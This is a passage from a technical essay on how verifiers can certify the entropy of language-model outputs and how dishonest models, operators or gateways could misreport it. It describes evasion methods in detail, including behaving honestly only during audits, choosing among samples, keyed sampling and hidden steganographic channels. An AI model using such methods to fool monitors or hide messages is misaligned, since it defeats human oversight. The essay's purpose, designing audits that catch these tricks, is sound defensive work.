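They also suggest that cryptography might reduce the number of samples needed. A prover could commit to its full dataset and supply a short proof about it, and the verifier would spot-check the proof with a few fresh samples. This remains future work, and there is no protocol for entropy yet.

### Computational and private variants

The 2022 and 2023 protocols work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) instead assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power and can't find two inputs with the same hash. This assumption lets its four-message protocol cover any property that a computer could decide in reasonable time from a full description of the distribution. The earlier protocols covered only properties such as entropy, which don't depend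 on which outputs have which probabilities. The new one could also check, for example, whether probabilities rise when certain features are present.

The number of samples is still about √N, and the lower bound also applies to provers with limited computing power. The protocol can handle an enormous set of possible texts with little extra work if the source can produce at most N of them. A language model sampled without truncation would not meet this condition, because it gives some probability to almost every string. Truncation removes many strings, but the number left can still be far too large.

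*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) protects the verifier's samples from the prover. This could matter if the samples came from users' conversations, which a verifier might collect so that the stack can't single out the verifier's requests. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any one sample barely changes the probability of any particular exchange or decision.

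Strong privacy largely removes the advantage of secret coin tosses in two-message protocols. Du and colleagues show that a strongly private protocol of this kind can be replaced with one in which the verifier sends only random bits that are independent of its samples. The protocol they build on, which is of this second type, uses about N^(2/3) samples. For N = 2⁴⁰, that is roughly 100 million instead of one million, though nobody has proved that so many are necessary. Du and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim about private protocols for provers with limited computing power after finding an error.

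### The sliding attack

A verifier can get past the √N limit only if it can ask for more than ordinary samples. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) let the verifier make pairwise conditional queries. It names two outputs, and an oracle (an idealised source of answers) returns one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If output A is twice as likely as B, the oracle returns A two thirds of the time.

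If a prover labels a few samples with their probabilities, these queries can check the ratios between them, but they can't detect a prover that changes every probability by the same factor. Biswas and colleagues call this a sliding attack. Their example compares a uniform distribution over N^(1/4) outputs with one over √N outputs. In either distribution, any two samples are equally likely, so every pairwise comparison gives a ratio of 1. A prover for the smaller distribution can therefore claim to have the larger one without being detected by comparisons between samples.

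With N = 2⁸⁰, the two distributions have 2²⁰ and 2⁴⁰ outputs. The smaller one is a stored list of the same size as in the earlier examples. If the stack reports 40 bits for every output on the list, each reported probability is too low by a factor of about a million, but the ratios between them are all correct.

The verifier can fix this by establishing the absolute probability of at least one output, then using ratios to work out the probabilities of the others. Since ratios are hard to measure when one output is far more likely than the other, the full protocol uses a reference output for each range of probabilities that matters.

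The verifier checks a reference probability by counting outputs. The prover names an output and claims a probability for it. The verifier uses pairwise queries to estimate what share of the total probability belongs to outputs about as likely as the named one, then divides that share by the claimed probability to get the number of such outputs the claim implies. If the share is 100 percent and the claim is 2⁻⁴⁰, there should be 2⁴⁰ of them.

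One way to check this number, if the claimed set is small enough, is for the prover to send the complete list. The verifier picks entries at random and compares each with a real sample in a few pairwise queries, which never return an entry that the source can't produce. If only 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ listed outputs were real, almost any random entry would show that the claim was false.

For larger sets, the verifier sends the prover a batch of random strings and asks it to identify one that the source can produce. If the true set is much smaller than claimed, the batch probably contains none, and a pairwise query exposes a false answer. To detect a set that is larger than claimed, the verifier hides one real sample among random strings and asks the prover to identify it. If the batch includes other strings that the source can produce, the prover can only guess.

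With this protocol, the number of samples and pairwise queries grows only as a power of log N. Biswas and colleagues prove that without a prover, some properties of this kind can require on the order of N^(1/3) pairwise queries. The protocol's messages are still long, containing about √N outputs, which is about a million for N = 2⁴⁰ and a trillion for N = 2⁸⁰.

### Replacing pairwise queries with forced prefixes

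A serving stack doesn't offer pairwise queries, which restrict the source to two chosen outputs, but it may accept forced prefixes, which restrict the source to all outputs that begin with a chosen prefix. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats drawing the next token after such a prefix as a special case of conditional sampling.

For some pairs, a forced prefix gives the same information. If two 40-bit strings differ only in the last bit, the verifier can force the first 39 bits and redraw the last one. But half of all random pairs differ in the first bit and so share no prefix. The verifier would then have to draw complete strings until one of the two appeared, which would take about 550 billion attempts on average if all 2⁴⁰ strings were equally likely.

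Forced prefixes, however, let a tester estimate the absolute probability of an output, while pairwise queries give only its ratio to another. This works because an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position sum to one. If the stack reports a probability of 1/2 for each of 40 bits but draws from a list of 2²⁰ strings, the resulting discrepancy of a factor of a million must appear at individual positions. Cutting outputs short and redrawing the next bit finds such positions in about 70 requests, without a prover or a message containing a million outputs.

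This works only if the stack samples from the same distribution for forced-prefix requests as for ordinary ones. In the protocol by Biswas and colleagues, the prover may lie but the oracle is trustworthy. Here, a single stack returns both the reported probabilities and the redrawn tokens.

The theory also covers impossible requests. The oracle in Biswas and colleagues returns a failure message if the source can't produce any of the named outputs, and *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* allows for a special symbol when a prefix has probability zero. A real stack can return ordinary text instead, so the verifier would not learn that the prefix was impossible.

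A stack could therefore answer ordinary requests from its stored list and send forced-prefix requests to the real model. The redrawn tokens would match the reported probabilities even though the ordinary outputs would not. If the verifier can't rule this out, it has to rely on repeats among ordinary outputs, and 400 outputs with no repeats prove only about 14.4 bits of Shannon entropy.

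## How a dishonest model or serving stack could misreport

A dishonest system can mislead a verifier by answering forced-prefix requests honestly but ordinary ones from a stored list. Other ways to mislead depend on which part of the system is dishonest, because each part controls different steps between the weights and the user.

### Who can change what

The model's weights determine the raw scores and therefore shape *q*, but the serving software computes the log-probabilities from those scores. To import the same library in every program, a misaligned model has to give that library's name a probability close to 1, and an honest stack then reports a surprisal close to zero. The model can still put its entropy into variable names or behave differently on prompts that look like tests. It can't make the reported entropy higher than its actual entropy unless it can edit the serving software,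 in which case it has the same powers as the operator.

Anyone who can modify the sampler, which draws the tokens, can make it draw from a distribution other than *q* or feed it predictable random numbers. A gateway or reseller relays requests and responses. It can change the requested temperature, choose which of several responses to return, or replace both the text and the reported log-probabilities, but it can't access the sampler's random numbers. The operator controls all of these steps.

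The operator's management may not know about a change. Chauvin and colleagues mention that harmful changes can enter a service through insiders, bad updates and compromised supply chains. They cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A modified system prompt changes *p* and *q* together, so correct log-probabilities would still describe the altered system. An unauthorized or faulty change to the sampler or gateway could make *p* and *q* differ.

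### Sampling more sharply than reported

The simplest misreport is to sample at a lower temperature than the log-probabilities describe. Anyone who controls the sampler can do this, and so can a gateway that lowers the requested temperature on a stack that reports raw log-probabilities. The lower temperature makes the model's most probable tokens more common, but it can't produce tokens to which the model assigns zero probability. If the mismatch affects every token, a bet on the actual sampling temperature detects it within about 40 tokens in the earlier example.

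A mismatch between the reported probabilities and those used for sampling is harder to notice when it affects only one token. Suppose the model chooses between eight libraries and gives one a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.1. The choice has 2.85 bits of entropy. If the sampler uses a temperature of 0.25 for this token only, the most likely library appears 92 percent of the time and the entropy drops to 0.62 bits. If the stack still reports the original probabilities, the average reported surprisal is 1.86 bits, which overstates the entropy by 1.24 bits.

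In the running example, the verifier certified 41.3 bits and could tolerate an overstatement of 1.3 bits. The certificate for the whole output would therefore still be true, even though the sampler had nearly fixed the choice of library. Counting how often each library appears would reveal the problem, because the favoured library would appear in about 368 of the 400 outputs instead of the expected 120.

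### Choosing the text first and adding probabilities later

A gateway or operator can also take the text from somewhere else, such as a list, another model or a person, and attach log-probabilities afterwards. This gives it complete control over the content. If it invents the log-probabilities, the verifier may catch it by sending the text back as a prompt and comparing the values, or by running the model independently if the weights are public.

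A deceiver is safer scoring the chosen text with the real model, but the text itself can still reveal the deception. Text from another source will often have higher surprisal under the model than the model's own output would, and text picked for fluency may have lower surprisal. Either difference creates a gap between surprisal and reported entropy, which the pooled test adds up over all tokens.

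The gap disappears if the deceiver fills a list with the model's own past outputs, because each text is then a typical sample with correct scores. The list can still be too short to provide 40 bits of entropy, and the deceiver can remove any text that doesn't suit its purpose. As before, only redrawn tokens or repeats can expose a short list.

### Choosing among honest samples

A gateway can influence the output without access to the sampler by requesting *n* answers, picking one by a secret rule, and passing it on with its real log-probabilities. A gateway may also choose among answers for ordinary reasons, such as returning the best of several drafts.

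The harm has a definite limit. A particular output *y* can be returned only if it is among the *n* draws, and the probability of that is at most *n* times its probability in a single draw:

p(y) ≤ n · q(y)

No output becomes more than *n* times as likely, so the min-entropy falls by at most log₂ *n* bits. For *n* = 16, the loss is at most 4 bits, so a source with 44 bits of min-entropy keeps at least 40.

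The same limit applies to the overstatement of Shannon entropy, which is the average of log₂(p(y)/q(y)), but the true maximum is lower. The most extreme rule ranks all possible outputs by a secret score and returns the highest-ranked draw. If no single output is likely, the overstatement approaches

log₂ n − (n − 1) / (n · ln 2)

and no rule for choosing among *n* independent draws exceeds it. The table also shows how often the chooser could return a favourite option that appears in one eighth of honest samples:

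| Samples per answer | Maximum loss of min-entropy | Maximum overstatement of Shannon entropy | Frequency of a favourite option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 23% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.92 bits | 41% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 2.65 bits | 88% |
| 64 | 6 bits | 4.58 bits | 99.98% |

If the verifier can't rule out that the output was chosen from 16 samples, it has to subtract 2.65 bits from its 41.3, which leaves 38.7, too few to meet the requirement. It could ask for longer outputs and certify, say, 50 bits. This would restore the certificate for the whole output, but choosing among samples could still steer the content. An option that appears in one sixteenth of honest samples could appear 64 percent of the time, and a flaw found in 1 percent of honest programs could appear in 15 percent.

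The chooser can also send a message by encoding it in its choices. A single output can then carry up to 4 bits, but the average is at most 2.65. A thousand outputs could carry up to about 2,650 bits, or about 330 characters of plain text.

Counting catches a preference for a visible feature, such as a library, but not a rule that looks random. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, analyse such a rule as a simple way to mark machine-written text. The software keeps drawing answers until a secret, random-looking function of the answer returns *b* zeros, which takes 2^b draws on average. For b = 4, every answer comes from a secret sixteenth of the possible outputs. Because the number of draws is unlimited, the loss of entropy can reach the full 4 bits.

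Someone who doesn't know the function can't detect this. To them, as Christ and colleagues explain, the function's value for a new text is indistinguishable from a fresh random number. So if no text is drawn twice, waiting for *b* zeros amounts to picking an answer at random, and the answers look like ordinary samples.

When a stack chooses between whole outputs, each extra bit of steering doubles the number of draws it needs, so 40 bits would take about a trillion draws per answer. This protection fails if the stack chooses in stages. Suppose it divides an answer into ten parts, draws 16 versions of each part, and picks one before continuing. This takes about as much compute as drawing 16 whole answers, but it can make an output up to 16¹⁰ times as likely, which is 40 bits of steering. A gateway can do the same if the operator accepts forced prefixes. The 4-bit limit for 16 draws therefore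 holds only if the verifier knows that the choice was between complete answers.

A model can also write several drafts in its reasoning and then copy out the one it prefers. If the serving stack is honest, the reported log-probabilities reveal the copying, because the tokens of the copied answer have probabilities close to 1.

### Behaving honestly only during audits

All the tests so far assume that the verifier's requests get the same treatment as everyone else's. A model that recognises a test could randomise its choices only during the test. An operator or gateway could also use a different sampler for known auditors. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers might already serve different variants of a model depending on the query.

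*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* proves a limit on tests that holds even if the stack can't recognise them. Suppose that, for each batch of requests, the stack answers the whole batch honestly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws it all from another distribution. Any test that always accepts an honest stack accepts this one with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the stack passes at least 90 percent of audits, whatever the batch size. Running more audits does help if the stack chooses independently each time. With 29 audits, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one receives a dishonest batch.

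A stack that recognises audits can pass all of them. The running example is easy to recognise, since few users send the same prompt 400 times, ask for log-probabilities or force the first half of an answer. Auditors can counter this by hiding audits in ordinary traffic. The pooled test and the betting tests allow this because they score each token in its own context and don't require repeated prompts. If a customer's software requests log-probabilities with every query and stores them, the customer's normal use supplies the data. If a stack misreports 1 percent of these outputs, a random sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one misreported output.

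Recording log-probabilities in normal use can also expose a dishonest model on an honest stack. If the model becomes predictable whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, the records of those conversations will show low surprisals. A dishonest stack can still target one customer or a rare topic. If it misreports one output in a million, random audits would have to check about three million outputs for a 95 percent chance of including a misreported one, so the customers at risk would have to test their own traffic.

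### Keyed sampling

In the most serious misreport, the sampler draws each token with the reported probability but uses random numbers that someone with a secret key can predict, so both the text and the log-probabilities look exactly as they should.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign a random-looking number to any label. Anyone with the seed or key can recompute the entire output.

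Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. A sampler can take a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if *u* is at most 0.7. If *u* comes from a pseudorandom function, "yes" still appears 70 percent of the time over many requests, and the reported 0.7 is correct as far as any practical test can show. But anyone who holds the function's key knows *u* in advance. If they also know the prompt and have the model, they can work out the answer before the sampler produces it.

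If Z includes the model's context, the key, and anything else that determines the random numbers, an output that appears to have 45 bits of entropy has a conditional entropy H(Y | Z) of zero. It appears to have 45 bits only because the verifier lacks the key.

A keyed sampler must use different numbers for each answer. If it used the same sequence each time, all 400 answers to one prompt would be identical. A counter that goes up with every request prevents this. The outputs then repeat no more often than honest ones, even in a sample of millions, so the repeat test doesn't detect the sampler. Redrawing tokens after a forced prefix doesn't detect it either, because each redraw uses a new number. A keyed sampler can produce any output the honest model can, so the server doesn't have a small set of outputs to hide, as it would with a stored list.

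Only someone who controls the sampler or its source of random numbers can do this. It lets the key holder predict the outputs, though not choose them. If 1 percent of the model's programs contain a flaw, the key holder can know which users will receive a flawed program. To make the flaw more common, they would have to try several keys or counter values and keep one that produces a flawed program. This is equivalent to choosing among several samples and takes as much work.

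Sending hidden messages is much easier. Christ and colleagues describe steganography as hiding a message so that only someone with a key can tell it is there. They mention an earlier scheme for language models in which the sender and receiver both know the distribution of every token. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so the sampler can use it in place of its random numbers, and the receiver can recover the bits from the tokens. An answer with 45 bits of entropy can carry up to about 45 bits this way, so the entropy that was supposed to rule out a covert channel is roughly the most that the channel can carry.

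A model that could itself predict the sampler's random numbers would be a worse problem. It could adjust its probabilities so that the sampler always picked a chosen token, while keeping the reported probabilities consistent with the overall token frequencies. Resampling the same position several times would expose this, because either the reported probabilities would vary between requests by far more than numerical noise, or the same token would keep coming back.

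### Watermarks as a harmless example

Providers can legitimately use keyed sampling to recognise text that their own models wrote. Christ and colleagues designed their main scheme for this purpose. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program can tell the marked model from the original, even if it can send both any prompts it likes and base each one on earlier answers. The entropy verifier is limited to the same kind of access, so all of its tests on tokens also fail to tell the two models apart.

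"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" simplifies the problem by writing each token as a string of bits. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 bits per token. For each bit, the detector recomputes *u*, the pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 that the sampler used to choose the bit. It then adds ln(1/u) to a score if the bit is 1, or ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In unrelated text, the average score is 1 per bit. In watermarked text, it is higher by 0.693 times the entropy of that bit, because the sampler produced a 1 only when *u* was small enough.

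A 100-token answer is about 1,700 bits long, and the score of unrelated text varies by about 41 points from chance alone. If the answer carries 45 bits of entropy, the watermark adds only about 31 points on average, which is too few to detect it reliably. Detection is this hard because the detector doesn't have the prompt. An accomplice with both the prompt and the model can rerun the sampler and compare every token.

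The detector also has to identify the numbers the sampler used for each answer. In the scheme by Christ and colleagues, the opening of the answer serves as the label. The sampler uses real randomness until the surprisal of the text reaches a set threshold, then switches to numbers computed from the key and the opening. With a threshold of 128 bits, a common security level, most answers in the running example would end before the switch. Longer ones would contain at least 128 bits that even the key holder couldn't predict. A provider could therefore use this watermark and still meet a 40-bit requirement. A dishonest operator could remove those bits by using a counter as the label instead of a random opening, and the verifier couldn't detect the change.

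*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes another design, in which a secret pseudorandom bit biases each binary token towards 0 or 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a 1, the sampler can use 0.6 when the secret bit is 1 and zero when it is 0. The secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average probability is still 0.3. Keyed sampling can remove all of a token's randomness, but here it removes only part. For someone who knows the secret bit, the token's entropy falls from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.49 bits.

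These secret bits form an error-correcting code, so the watermark survives some editing. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for watermarks that survive a small number of edits even by someone who knows the key. Its results also give watermarks that carry a message proportional in length to the text. Such a channel would still work if a gateway or user lightly edited the output.

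### Why no efficient test can detect keyed sampling

If the generator is secure, no efficient test can distinguish keyed outputs from honest ones. An attacker could use such a test to tell the generator's numbers from random ones, by running the model with the numbers in question and testing the outputs for keyed sampling. A secure generator rules this out. The argument also covers tests that use the log-probabilities, since these are the same in both cases.

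*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* uses the same argument to prove that no efficient verifier can check distributions with entropy of at least *h*, where *h* is some fixed power of the problem size. The proof replaces the sampler's random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed has only *h*/4 bits, so the new outputs have at most *h*/4 bits of entropy. The continuity bound for entropy then shows that the two distributions must differ noticeably, although no efficient test can tell them apart.

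Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all practical cryptography relies on them. The paper also proves the converse, that if one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient test could verify every efficiently samplable distribution.

The result describes what happens as the problem grows, so it doesn't directly apply to a requirement of exactly 40 bits. A seed a quarter that length has 10 bits and allows only 1,024 outputs, so a sample of 400 would contain many repeats. A keyed sampler with a counter avoids this weakness because all its outputs depend on one long key. In practice, the verifier would have to break a 128-bit key to detect the sampler.

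A verifier with unlimited computing power could detect answers generated pseudorandomly from a short key. Four hundred answers of 45 bits each have a total surprisal of 18,000 bits, but a short program and a 128-bit key are enough to reproduce them. The verifier could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and a wrong one would almost certainly fail to reproduce the answers. The paper generalizes this idea with a test that compares the surprisal of the samples with their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them. If that program is much shorter than the surprisal suggests, the samples didn't come from the claimed distribution.

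This test needs far fewer samples than counting repeats, but an exact version is impossible because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Computable versions are impractically slow if one-way functions exist. The test also assumes that the deceiver is a fixed program without a large store of data. A stored list of random answers has no short description, so only repeats can expose it. The paper makes a similar point about protocols for proving that a classical computer's output is random, since a dishonest computer can always have random-looking answers stored in advance.

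### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG is a pseudorandom generator that NIST approved in 2006. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of the point sQ, and computes its next secret number from sP.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* such that P = dQ. Multiplying the output point by *d* gives

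d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

which reveals the next secret number and with it all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Shumow and Ferguson didn't claim that anyone had chosen the points this way. Without *d*, nobody could tell by looking at P and Q.

The US National Security Agency helped develop the generator. NIST advised against using it after newspapers reported on leaked agency documents in 2013, and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewall software, and researchers found that someone had replaced the point Q. The firewalls still produced random-looking numbers, but a different party may have been able to predict them.

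In 2006, cryptographers also found a slight statistical bias in the generator's output, but correcting this separate flaw would not have shown whether anyone knew *d*. The attack using *d* would be harder on a language model, because an answer with 45 bits of surprisal reveals only about 45 bits of the random numbers behind it. That is too few to reconstruct the output point, though an operator who supplied the seed would not need to reconstruct it.

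### What NIST requires of a random source

NIST's later standard for hardware random sources requires more than statistical tests. The developer must explain how the source works and where its unpredictability comes from, state how much entropy it provides, and justify that figure with a technical argument, which need not include a probability model of the source. The developer must also protect the source from an adversary's knowledge or influence as far as possible, and the source's output must not follow any known algorithmic rule. A keyed sampler violates this last condition, but no test of its output would reveal the violation.

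The laboratory then tests at least a million raw samples. NIST takes the lowest of the developer's estimate and the laboratory's estimates, so a good test result can't raise a low estimate from the developer. The final version of the standard added a note that the statistical methods "should not replace in-depth analysis of noise sources". Kelsey also warns in his NIST presentation, *Heuristic and Mathematical Models*, that statistical tests alone are not strong evidence for an entropy estimate. His definition of min-entropy accounts for everything the attacker knows, which would include a sampling key.

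The standard also requires 1,000 restarts of the source, with 1,000 samples after each. Validation fails if the entropy estimated from these samples is less than half the initial estimate. This catches a source that seems random during one long run but produces related sequences after each restart. A serving stack could have the same fault by accident, for example if its sampler used the same seed every time it restarted. A verifier who can have the stack restarted could test for this, but a keyed sampler that keeps its counter across restarts would pass.

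NIST's laboratories examine raw samples from the source, but the verifier sees only tokens, after the sampler has combined its random numbers with the model's probabilities. The verifier could ask the operator for the same kind of documentation, including who can read the seeds, but a dishonest operator can write a convincing description of a generator it doesn't use. The verifier would need to check the computation or help generate the random numbers.

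## Checking the computation or drawing the tokens oneself

Keyed sampling leaves no trace in the tokens or their log-probabilities, so no practical test of the stack's output can rule it out. The verifier has to rerun the model, get evidence of how the stack computed and drew each token, or draw the tokens itself.

### Rerunning a model with public weights

If the weights are public, the verifier can run its own copy of the model on each prompt and finished output, and get the log-probability of every token in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) notes that such a pass is often three to five times as fast as generation, because the hardware processes all the tokens at once. If the results match the report to within numerical noise, *q* is the public model's distribution at the requested settings, but the match doesn't show that the stack drew the text from *q*.

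Other tests compare the stack's text with text from the reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Their statistic combines the average counts for three kinds of pairs:

D = E[matches, both from the API] + E[matches, both from the reference] − 2 · E[matches, one from each]

If the API and the reference have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and *D* is zero. With 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and ten samples per prompt, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These models were either watermarked or quantised (run at lower numerical precision). Counting exact repeats of whole answers worked less well, because small samples may contain none.

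In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. It flagged 11 endpoints, some of which were further from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have been.

However, *D* can be zero even when the entropies differ greatly, because it compares each position separately. Suppose the reference produces 40 random bits, while the API returns a fixed string half the time and the same string with every bit flipped the other half. Two API answers agree at either all 40 positions or none, with equal probability, so they agree at 20 on average. So do two reference answers, or one answer from each. *D* is therefore zero, although the API's output has 1 bit of entropy and the reference's has 40.

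In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request only one answer per prompt from the API and generate 100 with the reference model. They rank the vocabulary at each position by the reference model's probabilities and score an answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. They then find the percentile of the API's score among the 100 reference scores. If the models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test measures how far they depart from this. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit hard to recognise.

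Zhu and colleagues let a dishonest API send anywhere from none to all of its requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for three models quantised to 4 bits, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions, so the test mostly missed them. The test detected hidden system prompts that disabled safety behaviour more easily, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the method against a provider that knows how it works.

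This test can also miss a complete lack of entropy. A stack could run the real model once for each prompt, store the answer and return it every time. Each stored answer is a genuine sample, so its percentile has the correct distribution. The test by Gao and colleagues would detect ten identical answers, but if the stack drew from a list of 2²⁰ genuine answers per prompt, a repeat would appear in only about 0.1 percent of audits. Reference-model tests can therefore give good evidence about which model wrote the text, but not about how many different texts the stack could have returned.

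### Fingerprints, proofs and sealed hardware

A provider can also send evidence of the computation with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe TOPLOC, which records the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer and their positions. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares the values. A similar method, LOGIC, uses the 20 highest log-probabilities at selected token positions.

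Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact version, Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the hidden values by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers. It detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than existing fingerprints.

A provider would have to run the correct model to fake these fingerprints, so it would save nothing by using a cheaper one. But a provider that wants to steer the output may be willing to pay to run the correct model anyway. It can choose any text, run the correct model on it and send perfect fingerprints, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Fingerprints are therefore evidence that *q* is right, but they don't show how the provider chose the tokens.

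Zero-knowledge proofs can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular result, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 400 answers of 100 tokens each would take more than three years.

Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the operator can't inspect or alter, and it can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100 but notes that only certain Nvidia chips support the feature. The signed statement can cover sampling if the program includes the sampler and the random numbers come from inside the environment. The verifier then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security.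 The operator could still use a gateway outside the chip to request several answers and return the one it prefers, unless the program prevents this.

### Proving only a few requests

*IMMACULATE* makes proofs practical by requiring them for only a small random sample of requests. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. For each request, it records the scores behind every token choice and returns a hash of that record with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the hash, when the provider can no longer change the record.

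The provider must then prove that the returned tokens follow from the recorded scores, and that the published model gives similar scores for the same text. Numerical noise makes exact equality too strict a requirement, so the proof shows how far apart the two sets of scores are at each token. For Llama 3 70B at its normal precision, the total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of tokens. The share rose to 1.7 percent when the provider used 8-bit numbers, and to 11 percent when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model.

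On individual requests, the method detected 8-bit precision between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It detected model substitution at least 42 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate at less than one in 100,000 requests. Recording the scores reduced the provider's throughput by at most 1 percent. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. The prototype ran it in a sealed area of a CPU, so it still relied on trusted hardware.

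These low detection rates are enough if a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, as Guo and colleagues assume. If an audit detects 1 percent of dishonest answers and never flags an honest one, about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of catching such a provider. In the running example, misreporting 2.2 percent of the outputs could invalidate the 40-bit certificate. At that rate, the verifier would need about 13,600 audits for the same chance, assuming that the proof detects false entropy as often as it detects lower precision.

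Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider is economically rational, and they exclude attacks that increase its computing costs. These assumptions fit a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but not a rogue employee or misaligned system that uses extra computing power to steer answers.

In the published algorithm, the server itself chooses the random seed for sampling. The proof confirms that the tokens follow from this seed and the recorded scores, but not that the seed was random. A server could try 16 seeds for each answer and record only the one whose output it prefers, or compute every seed from a secret key.

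### Sharing the random seed

A verifier can close this gap by choosing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues do so with Token-DiFR, which uses the fact that many serving programs, including vLLM, sample by adding random noise to the scores. The noise follows a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Gumbel, and the sampler picks the token with the highest total:

token = the *i* that maximises zᵢ + T · gᵢ

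Here zᵢ is the raw score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. Over many seeds, the sampler picks each token with its softmax probability, but a single seed fixes all the noise and therefore the choice. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of −0.3, 1.2 and 0.5. The totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.5, so the sampler must pick the second token. If the stack returns the first token instead, that token's total is 0.5 below the winning total. Token-DiFR averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest hardware.

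In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the method reliably detected a wrong seed or 4-bit quantisation after 100 to 500 tokens, and smaller deviations within a few thousand. It also detected when a provider had adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average surprisal matched the original's, whereas a test based on average surprisal did little better than guessing.

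The weakest results came from Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest baseline mixed different processors. The simple average of the scores then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a sampler that chose evenly between the top two tokens at 1 percent of positions. Other ways of combining the scores, which give more weight to rare large shortfalls, detected both. Serving a hidden purpose may require changing only a few tokens, so an entropy verifier should use one of these other methods.

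Exact reproduction is possible on matching hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two H100 machines in which the scores and tokens were always identical, though an A100 gave slightly different scores. The operator's receipt records the seed, so anyone with the same setup can check the answer. If the operator chose the seed, however, a correct receipt doesn't rule out that the operator tried several seeds.

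The entropy is genuine only if the verifier draws each seed at random and makes it long enough. A 32-bit seed can lead to at most 2³² outputs for a fixed prompt and model, which limits the entropy to 32 bits however high the reported surprisals are. The verifier must also keep the seed secret until it sends the request. If the verifier doesn't want to choose the seed alone, the stack can send a hash of a random number, the verifier can reply with a random number of its own, and the two numbers together can form the seed. Neither side can then choose the seed, but the verifier should count any requests that the stack abandons after learning it.

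Even with a good seed, ordinary numerical noise leaves some room for manipulation. If two tokens in a hundred are near-ties between three options, a manipulated stack can encode about 3 bits in the choice of those tokens without making the output look unusual.

A shared seed also gives the stack all the random numbers before it computes its probabilities. The stack could shift those probabilities to make the sampler select a particular token, so the verifier needs the weights to check them. Users can already audit providers of public models at a temperature of zero, which requires no seed, but greedy decoding has no entropy to certify. A provider could also behave honestly only at temperature zero.

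### Drawing each token with secret coins

The verifier doesn't need the weights if it reveals its random choices one token at a time. It sends the prompt and asks for the next token's probabilities. It then draws a token with its own random numbers, ignoring any token the stack picked, and sends its choice back as a forced prefix. It repeats this until it draws the end token.

Let Z contain everything the stack knows or will use, including any stored list, secret key, hidden context and random numbers of its own. Given Z and the tokens so far, the reported distribution qₜ is fixed before the verifier draws. The verifier's random numbers are independent of Z, so

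P(Yₜ = y | Z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = qₜ(y)

Multiplying these probabilities over all positions gives the probability of the whole output:

P(Y = y | Z) = Πₜ qₜ(yₜ) = q(y)

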